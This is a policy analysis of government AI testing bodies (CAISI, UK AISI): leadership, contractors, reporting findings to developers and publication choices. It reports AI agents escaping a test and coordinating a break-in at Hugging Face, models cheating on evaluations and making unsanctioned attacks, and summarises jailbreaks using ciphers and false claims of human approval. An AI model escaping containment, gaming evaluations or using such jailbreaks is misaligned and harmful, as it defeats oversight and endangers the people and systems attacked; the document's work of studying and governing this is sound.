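CAISI also could not offer recruits stable leadership in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer calls him highly respected and attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The government could have handled any financial conflict of interest in an ordinary way, such as by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic's models. His removal gave other researchers at AI laboratories reason to fear that they could lose a government job because of a past employer.

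His successor, Chris Fall, had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after about three months. A department official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November ABC News reported that Raman was still doing both jobs.

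The official's explanation makes Fall's departure look less alarming, but it also means the department chose a temporary head for the months when it blocked Fable and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISSI played only a marginal part in those decisions, although its staff seem to have tested Fable days before the order. In May the department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISSI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments.

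Control of the centre was then shifting from the Commerce Department to the White House, according to press reports that all rely on unnamed sources. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an October report in The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. In November two former officials told ABC News that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

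### Political pressure or greater influence

Critics of the arrangement told ABC News they feared officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the testing. Burns's removal supports the critics' concern, because the White House had already let its view of one company affect who ran the centre that tests that company's models.

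Others think that working closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. The Fable order, which by Anthropic's account conflicted with CAISSI's own findings, illustrates the problem. An adviser in the White House might have got officials to read the test results before the order was issued.

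The White House could get the same benefit from regular briefings, without taking control of the centre's managers. An informal reporting line also leaves few records, so if a White House aide asked CAISSI to soften a finding or test a rival company first, Congress might never find out. The centre would be safer with a formal reporting line and a rule that its technical findings go to Congress unaltered, though officials could still reject its advice.

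It is also unclear who is in charge. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", and named four officials, including Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A CAISSI official could now take a worrying result to Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton, and no law requires any of them to act on it.

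The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, so keeping CAISI there would not make it neutral. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer. The Energy Department would suit the testing best because it has supercomputers and weapons experts. The House bill would only order a study of a smaller move, from NIST to elsewhere in Commerce.

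Congress could also protect the director from dismissal. Before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. A similar rule would have required the White House to explain itself in Burns's case, though it would not have saved Burns's job. Such a rule is a weak safeguard by itself, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving that notice.

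AISI is not fully independent either. It belongs to a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In the same October package that gave AISI more money, the Treasury announced a new laboratory to apply AI to biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than three times AISI's planned budget for the year. The credits don't go to AISI, but ministers now risk losing them if AISI's findings anger either company. Ministers don't seem to have silenced AISI so far. Five weeks after the announcement, it published the results showing that OpenAI's models had beaten Zero Energy.

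### Contractors and Scale's chemistry test

CAISSI has a few dozen staff, so it has to get some of its expertise from outside. It has a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models and has long supplied developers with training data. The partners announced the agreement in February 2025 and published their first test, DualChem, 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale provided experience in building tests, and CAISSI contributed its knowledge of the risks.

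DualChem consists of 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed them. The questions cover processes that could produce either a useful substance or a dangerous one, to test how a model handles a request when the purpose is unclear. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can easily learn to refuse.

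Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results are useful evidence about safeguards but, as with other written tests, weaker evidence about uplift.

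Scale has its own interests in the work. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "go build this over and over again" in other subjects, so Scale benefits if the government thinks it needs more tests. In 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale. Scale keeps the questions secret, so outsiders must trust a company partly owned by one developer to guard a test used on every developer's models. CAISI could reduce the risk by keeping some questions that Scale never sees and checking whether any developer's models do suspiciously well on Scale's questions.

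### The NSA's double role and federally funded research centres

The NSA has far more money and many more cleared experts than CAISSI, but *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to its role in the June executive order, under which the agency's director both sets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it. No outside expert checks either step, so a mistake in the threshold could go unnoticed.

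If the NSA gave models too few tokens, for example, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and the officials who had set the token limit would see nothing wrong with the result. An outside team that repeated the test with a higher limit would find the error. Having separate teams also makes it harder to move the threshold to catch or spare a particular company.

The criticism slightly overstates the NSA's control, since other agencies help develop the benchmark and the director must consult their officials, but the director still makes the final decision. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. A model that is very good at hacking could help with that work, and designating it gives the government up to 30 days of early access. Nothing in the order suggests that the NSA would abuse this, but its judgment would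 be more credible if it shared the decision.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres are outside the government and do long-term research for a sponsoring agency. The proposal names four with experience in AI and cybersecurity: a MITRE centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure buildings and government contracts, so they could start sooner than a new body. Their agreements restrict outside work, and they don't depend on developers' fees.

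The assessors depend on the Defense Department, however, which already funds them and would appoint them. The NSA is part of that department, so a centre that found a serious fault in the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its main customer. The assessors would be more independent if CAISI or Congress chose them. An extra review that began when a model arrived would use some of the 30 days. Assessors could avoid this by checking the benchmark beforehand and auditing a few decisions afterwards.

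The Federation would leave final decisions to cleared federal officials. It compares this with FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies use them. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Publishing them would cost little, reveal nothing about the classified benchmark and show companies that failed to qualify what to improve.

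### Evaluators paid by developers

OpenAI's proposal and the draft Great American AI Act would both have private evaluators, certified or licensed by CAISSI, do much of the checking. Transformer reports that under the Act, each frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Private testing is attractive because developers, rather than taxpayers, would pay most of the cost. If five developers each hired a 20-person team, 100 people would be examining models, several times the number CAISI's present budget covers. Private firms can also offer higher salaries and recruit without federal hiring delays.

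The evaluators would then depend on the companies they judge. An evaluator with four clients that pay equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason not to be the harshest in the market. Assigning evaluators to developers at random, as Anthropic suggests, would help. Developers could also pay into a common fund, from which CAISSI would pay the evaluators.

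Even with licensing, CAISSI would need its own experts. Its staff would have to read the evaluators' work and repeat some of the tests. Otherwise, a licence would show only that a firm had completed the paperwork. OpenAI suggests that assessors could use AI to do some of the work. This could save a great deal of time. But an assessor that relied on a developer's own model to examine that developer might miss problems that the model tends not to detect, so it would also need a model from another company.

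CAISSI could get smaller help elsewhere. Other agencies could lend it staff or pay it to test models for them, though IFP considers these stopgaps. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including fellowships for technical experts. Charitable money could make these fellowships more attractive, but the foundation should refuse money from frontier developers, because CAISSI might otherwise rely on the companies it tests.

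### Sharing the work between governments

Governments can also divide the work among themselves. AISI and CAISI have agreed to share research and model testing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that it would be good for the US to be able to do what AISI does, because the frontier laboratories are American. Until it can, the US benefits somewhat from Britain's testing, since a developer that fixes a weakness found by AISI also protects its American customers.

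Sharing helps most with the slow work of building tests. If two institutes each spend five months building a cyber range and then exchange them, each can test a model on two networks after building only one. They can also repeat each other's tests to catch mistakes such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy. Sharing classified material is harder, and each government has national interests to protect. British officials may not want to publish a result that embarrasses an ally, and American officials may not want a foreign institute to see a model that they consider a military advantage.

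A wider network of institutes grew out of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Its members include the US, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, according to veda.ng, a personal website. OpenAI wants the network to develop shared ways of measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research. The company hopes the institutes could eventually check whether countries are following agreed safeguards. That would require much more access than the institutes have now, because the evidence is inside the laboratories.

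Many governments may have little testing capacity to share. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The assessment would miss secret programmes, so some governments may be better prepared than they look.

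Qiao and colleagues call for governments to coordinate their tests so that they can compare and check the results. Contributors to the report include the Chinese AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. Such companies might prefer common tests to American evaluations that treat them as a threat. Their involvement also helps, because tests that cover only American models would miss a large part of the frontier. Institutes could begin with open-weight models, which every country can download and test without asking a rival government for access.

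## Telling developers and defenders: private reporting and what follows

Testers can rarely fix what they find. If AISI finds a way around a model's filters, only the developer can change the filters. If it finds that a model can break into company networks, the developer can restrict the model, but companies also have to strengthen their networks, because someone may steal that model or release an equally capable one. Testers therefore usually tell developers and cyber defence agencies before they publish anything, and sometimes instead of publishing.

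Government buyers can act on findings too. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI at the point of purchase. A buyer that knows about an unfixed weakness can refuse the product, which gives the developer a commercial reason to fix it.

### From a finding to a fix

If testers find a prompt that gets a model to write a computer worm despite its safeguards, they first have to confirm the finding. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they run it repeatedly on the version that customers use, and a specialist checks that the worm would spread. They should also try the request on other models. Amazon's discovery about Fable looked much less alarming once Anthropic had done this.

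Next, the testers judge how serious the weakness is. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic began drafting with other companies would help them do this. A prompt that anyone can copy from a forum and use for every kind of attack is urgent, while one that an expert must spend two days adapting for each request can usually wait.

The testers and the developer then agree on a time for the fix. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days before they publish, but that period is a poor guide for AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers may be able to tighten a filter within days, while retraining the model could take weeks. For an open-weight model, no fix will reach the copies people have already downloaded. A new filter may also refuse more harmless requests, as Fable's did, which is a reason not to rush.

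After the fix, the testers retry the original prompt, along with reworded versions, because a filter trained on one jailbreak may miss a similar one. They also try some harmless requests that the fix might block by mistake. Developers can also repeat old attacks on new models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, to check that fixed weaknesses have not returned.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 percent got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 10 attempts would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also has to notice people who keep trying. OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from accounts the company considers high-risk.

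A finding about capability is harder to deal with, because a developer can't easily remove a model's ability to exploit software flaws without making it worse at finding and repairing them. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or limit who gets the model, but defenders still have to prepare for attackers who get a similar capability elsewhere.

### The joint safeguard tests of 2025

In 2025 CAISI and AISI tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both developers described the results that September. CAISI's researchers had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and acts for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem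 within one business day.

AISI focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports, some of which led to changes in its filters. The two institutes got past Anthropic's safeguards by disguising harmful requests with ciphers and by falsely claiming that a human had approved them. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards, because blocking only that technique would not have stopped similar ones.

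These cases show that private reports can lead to quick and substantial repairs when a developer cooperates. But the developers chose which cases to describe, and they had little reason to publicize any warnings they had ignored. The one-day repair is also a misleading standard for other findings because it dealt partly with conventional software flaws. Engineers can often fix those completely, but they can seldom do the same for a weakness in how a model responds to language.

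### How often companies visibly respond

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for a broader pattern. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

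Many of the findings contained nothing for a company to fix. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

A company's response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk. A general statement welcoming outside research would not count, nor would a fix made without mentioning the evaluators.

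| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a qualifying public response | 25 (14.0%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

Casper and his colleagues also looked for effects on public policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, but only one case involved binding action.

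Companies may have fixed some of the 154 serious problems, 86 percent of the total, for which no response is documented. If they had quietly fixed half of these, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent, including the 25 with documented responses. The published result would be the same. A company may have good reasons for silence, since describing a new filter in detail can help people get around it. Even a documented response doesn't prove that the measure worked.

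The sample also leaves out findings that nobody published. If AISI privately reported a weakness, the case would appear in the data only if somebody later wrote about it, whether the developer fixed the weakness or ignored the warning. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often developers make repairs, though it is good evidence of how rarely outsiders can trace a finding to a repair.

That is still a serious criticism of the companies. A developer could satisfy the definition with a few sentences naming the evaluator and the measure, as OpenAI did for CAISI's work in 2025. When developers say nothing, evaluators may not learn which findings were useful, and a rival with the same weakness may not learn that it needs fixing.

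The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. These arrangements don't have to give testers the power to compel a fix. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days. The board then publicly records whether it finds the answer acceptable. AISI could do much the same, leaving out technical details that would help attackers.

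### What Britain told defenders in December

The NCSC published advice on 1 December, the same day AISI published the Zero Energy results, so it must have seen the results early enough to write a response. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes that advice in detail.

The agency asked organisations to reassess their cyber risk, starting with anything they connect to the internet. It considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, as fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* also reports. A company might have accepted an old, awkward server as a manageable risk when exploiting it took days of skilled work. That judgement may no longer hold when a model can do the work for a few hundred dollars.

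For each system that stays online, the NCSC wants organisations to know it exists, maintain it quickly enough, detect suspicious activity on it, and be able to isolate and recover it. It advises them to put many internet systems behind identity checks or corporate private networks, and to patch "within hours (rather than days)". If they can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, it says they should plan to replace or remove it, and assume until then that someone may already have compromised it. The NCSC also recommends using passkeys, testing backups and rehearsing incident response.

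Faster patching can greatly reduce the time that known holes stay open. Suppose a company has to install 40 urgent patches a year on its internet-facing systems. If each takes nine days, the delays add up to 360 days, so on average the company has about one known hole open at any time. If each takes 12 hours, the total is only 20 days. But an organisation that patches within hours has less time to check whether an update will break something, and a faulty update could be dangerous in a hospital. Taking unnecessary systems offline avoids that problem because they no longer need urgent patches.

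The NCSC warned readers not to conclude from the test results that today's models can break into every well-defended organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet official standards such as Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification of basic protections. It also expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, though detection helps only if someone responds in time.

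Defenders may have only a few months before open-weight models catch up. AISI's reporting suggests that these models trail the frontier by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so with the same lag, attackers would have an open-weight equivalent between January and March.

None of the measures the NCSC recommended was new, and officials had been warning of faster attacks for months. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the US, said AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published in September, reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted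 attacks since September. These attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

The test results added evidence to an existing warning. Security managers could use them to justify a request for money and to estimate roughly what an attack would cost. It is not yet known how many organisations followed the advice, and many small ones have nobody who could patch a server within hours.

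### Warnings that arrive late or go unheeded

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and Constantin put the launch about two weeks before 2 December, so OpenAI had roughly a week to act on the results before release. It could have adjusted a filter or restricted some accounts in that time, but probably could not have retrained the model and had AISI test it again. OpenAI gave the model its "Critical" cyber rating at launch, so it already recognised the danger that AISI later described in public. A surprising result would have been much harder to deal with in a week.

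The developer normally decides whether a repair is good enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a process in which developers evaluate their own protections and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. Outside assessors can only support those judgements. A developer might reject a recommendation for a sound reason, such as evidence that the jailbreak gives attackers no useful help, or for a commercial one, such as a rival's upcoming launch.

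In ordinary software security, researchers can put pressure on a slow company by publishing a flaw when the deadline for fixing it passes. AISI would risk losing early access to a developer's models if it did this, because that access depends on goodwill. CAISI can't threaten to publish while the administration stops it from publishing assessments. Either body can repeat an attack on the public version of a model to learn whether it still works. But if it doesn't disclose anything, customers won't know that it warned the developer or whether the developer acted on the warning.

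Evaluators working inside a developer could check when a warning arrived, who read it and whether engineers installed the fix. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. Embedded evaluators have also investigated the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

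The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also says companies should let them describe disagreements with company staff. Outsiders could then more easily tell whether a developer had considered and rejected a warning or never answered it. But embedding is voluntary, so a developer that had ignored a warning could refuse to let the evaluators in.

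## Deciding what to publish

White House officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre published another one within six weeks, but all its publications about individual models since then have concerned Chinese ones. In the same months, AISI published detailed and sometimes embarrassing results about the leading American models.

### The halt and the record since

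The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had ordered the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The sources expected the centre to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

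The publication record is easier to establish than the wording of the order. Most of the dates below come from NIST's website, but the first report's date comes from the footnotes to a letter by Senator Ted Budd (2026), and the last report's date comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

| Date | Model | Main finding |
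|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Shortcomings and security risks |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier |
| 9 June 2026 | (The Journal reports the halt) | |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
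| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, tested jointly with AISI | Well below the best American models at hacking |
| 17 September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

CAISI published reports on Chinese models faster after the order than before it, with three in the 100 days after 9 June and three in the previous eight months. NIST does not explain this on its pages for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Officials may have lifted the pause, or may never have meant it to cover foreign models.

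No report devoted to an American model has appeared since June, but CAISI had stopped producing them much earlier. The last two that are easy to find are joint evaluations with AISI, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. NIST's list of the centre's work shows none after that, though the list isn't conclusive because it omits at least one report, on Kimi K2 Thinking. Still, the June order seems to have extended a gap in these reports that had already lasted 18 months.

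CAISI's reports on Chinese models do include American models for comparison. In December 2025 CAISI published the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on eight benchmarks alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test, and Opus 4 solved 46.9 percent. The text of the July 2026 report on Kimi K3 compares it with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", but doesn't name them and gives only their average. An average of 20 successes in 41 tasks could mean that two models each succeeded 20 times, or that one succeeded 35 times and the other five.

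In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) stated too broadly that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". By then CAISSI had published the three assessments from after the halt and its October advice on incidents involving AI agents. It is more accurate to say that the centre doesn't publish what it learns from testing American models before their release.

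NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* counted more than 40 evaluations that the centre had completed by 5 May, published or not. The press has also misread this figure. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claimed that the centre had published more than 40 before the halt. Only five public reports from before 5 May are easy to trace: the two joint ones from 2024 and the first three in the table. If each counts as one evaluation, CAISI had kept about seven in eight of its results private before it was ordered to stop publishing.

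### Senator Budd's letter and questions from Congress

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's new role in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers build on the work, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

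CAISSI published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks later. It isn't clear whether the letter influenced this. The reports since June have met only half of his request. They show how Chinese models compare with American ones, which was one of his main concerns. His argument about helping researchers applies equally to American models, where an outside team might find a mistake in CAISSI's tests or a better way to run them.

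In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. A group of senators also questioned the administration about the new voluntary framework for testing models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that their questions included which agencies would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem. The senators asked for an answer within 30 days and warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

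### The unpublished federal framework

On 4 August officials met companies at the White House to show them the finished framework for voluntary reviews under the June executive order. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), an official acknowledged this the day before the meeting, but added that it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

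Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed that complaint on 1 September after four agencies failed to produce documents it had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part, the terms on which they do so, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. The Information reported that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce key documents.

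The usual reasons for secrecy are weak here. Publishing a deadline for returning a model, or a rule on who may log in to it, would not help anyone write malware. The document may contain some security arrangements worth protecting, since Axios expected it to cover confidentiality, insider risks and intellectual property. Officials could black out those passages and publish the rest.

Companies outside the process have the most practical complaint. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Leaving open models out spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A hospital choosing between two systems might well treat a federal review as a safety certificate, although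 nobody has published what the review covers.

The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If officials gave one company's model two days of review and a rival's 30, an outsider could not tell whether the rules allowed it. Protect Democracy argues that companies can't learn why officials excluded them, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Even a company that has read the rules may not know how officials applied them to its competitors.

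Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill for civilian oversight, told Fortune that this work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISSI is already part of a civilian department, and moving the work to a civilian agency would help only if that agency could publish.

Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with what followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's servers. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 agent records to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board, and found that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to look open after a public accident,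 so this is weak evidence of how it would treat one the public didn't know about. But it shows that a detailed account of a serious security failure can become public within weeks.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

AISI names models such as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the titles of its reports. It usually gives the number of attempts and the main limits of the test. AISI was more cautious at first, and identified the models only by colours in its first technical results, published in May 2024.

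AISI also describes its private tests without releasing them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises one such report, in which AISI disclosed that its suite had 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, on subjects such as cryptography and web exploitation. These details show readers which skills the score covers without showing developers which problems to train a model on.

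AISI also gives away much of its software. Inspect, the framework it uses to run evaluations, has been open to everyone since April 2024. In June 2026, AISI released parts of the research code behind its tests. Other institutes can use these tools to run comparable tests on their own tasks.

Not every result is published promptly. In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking. It also disclosed that its internal evaluations of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to 10 months. Publishing that figure sooner could have helped companies decide how quickly to strengthen their networks, without giving attackers anything useful.

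AISI's list of publications includes several reports devoted to one model's hacking ability, but none devoted to how much one model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. AISI has tested models for this second risk since at least 2024, and published some combined results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The difference is reasonable, because companies can respond to a hacking result by installing a patch, while a city can do little about a named chatbot being good at explaining nerve agents.

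AISI does not explain on its publications page who reviews a draft or whether a developer may ask for changes. It would make sense for the developer to check the facts and for the NCSC to look for details that would help attackers. But without a published procedure, readers can't tell whether a result was left out because it was dangerous, unfinished or unwelcome. AISI could fix this by publishing a single page on who sees a draft, for how long, and who makes the final decision.

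### Four reasons for secrecy

The most serious argument against publication is that it helps attackers. For example, CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Criminals could use these findings to choose a model. But anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and a criminal could find out in an afternoon whether it refused to write an exploit. Many companies that would have to defend themselves had no such reason to test the model, so they probably learned more from the report than criminals did.

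Publishing a new method of attack carries risks that publishing a score does not. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers and the researchers who build filters need to know about such a technique to defend against it, but a description detailed enough for them may also be enough for a skilled attacker. The case for publishing depends on whether developers have had time to respond and on how much of the working method the tester leaves out.

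An October study of biological models falls somewhere between the two. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it. That finding could give a malicious expert a hint. But publishing it seems better than keeping it secret, because a developer that wrongly believed the safeguard was permanent might publish the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody could then recall them.

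Developers also want to protect trade secrets. This is a good reason to keep unannounced models and the documents developers give testers confidential, but not to hide a test score after release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch and published the results afterwards, on 1 December. Rivals learned from the results that the model was very good at breaking into networks, which OpenAI had already announced by rating it "Critical", but they did not learn how OpenAI had trained it.

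Developers may stop sharing models if the published results are embarrassing. AISI has taken this risk several times. In July it published cheating rates for five models by OpenAI and Anthropic. In August it reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked real people during an evaluation. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. OpenAI still shared GPT-6.2 Astra with AISI in November.

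One company's cooperation is weak evidence of how the others would act, and a developer could refuse access privately. American developers may also worry more about what officials do with a result than about who reads it. The Commerce Department took Fable off the market without publishing any test result, and keeping CAISSI's reports secret would not have protected Anthropic from that order.

Publishing a test's tasks can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers. For the Kimi K3 report, CAISI and AISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A developer could train a model on those flaws. The two institutes also used The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. AISI had been publishing scores on that network for months, along with its size and the number of steps in the attack,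 but a model could not learn how to complete any step from these figures. Testers can therefore publish results without spoiling a test, as long as they keep its tasks private.

### What readers do with a published result

Publication lets outsiders find errors. CAISI released a full 21-page report on GLM-5.2, with appendices on the benchmarks and scoring methods. AISI tested the same model separately. Both institutes found it similar to Opus 4.6 on one set of hacking tasks, but on AISI's longer cyber ranges it performed more like Opus 4.5, an older model. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind the frontier by the first measure and seven by the second. A reader who saw only the first result might have thought that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every kind of attack.

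*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is also open about its weaknesses. It warns that the model's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark, while other models' scores rest on many more tasks. It also gives the limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, which Kimi K3 completed once in 10 attempts. A critic who thinks the model needs more tokens to do its best can repeat the public part of the test with a higher limit. NIST updated the page on 12 August but did not list what had changed. A short note of corrections would have made the report easier to trust.

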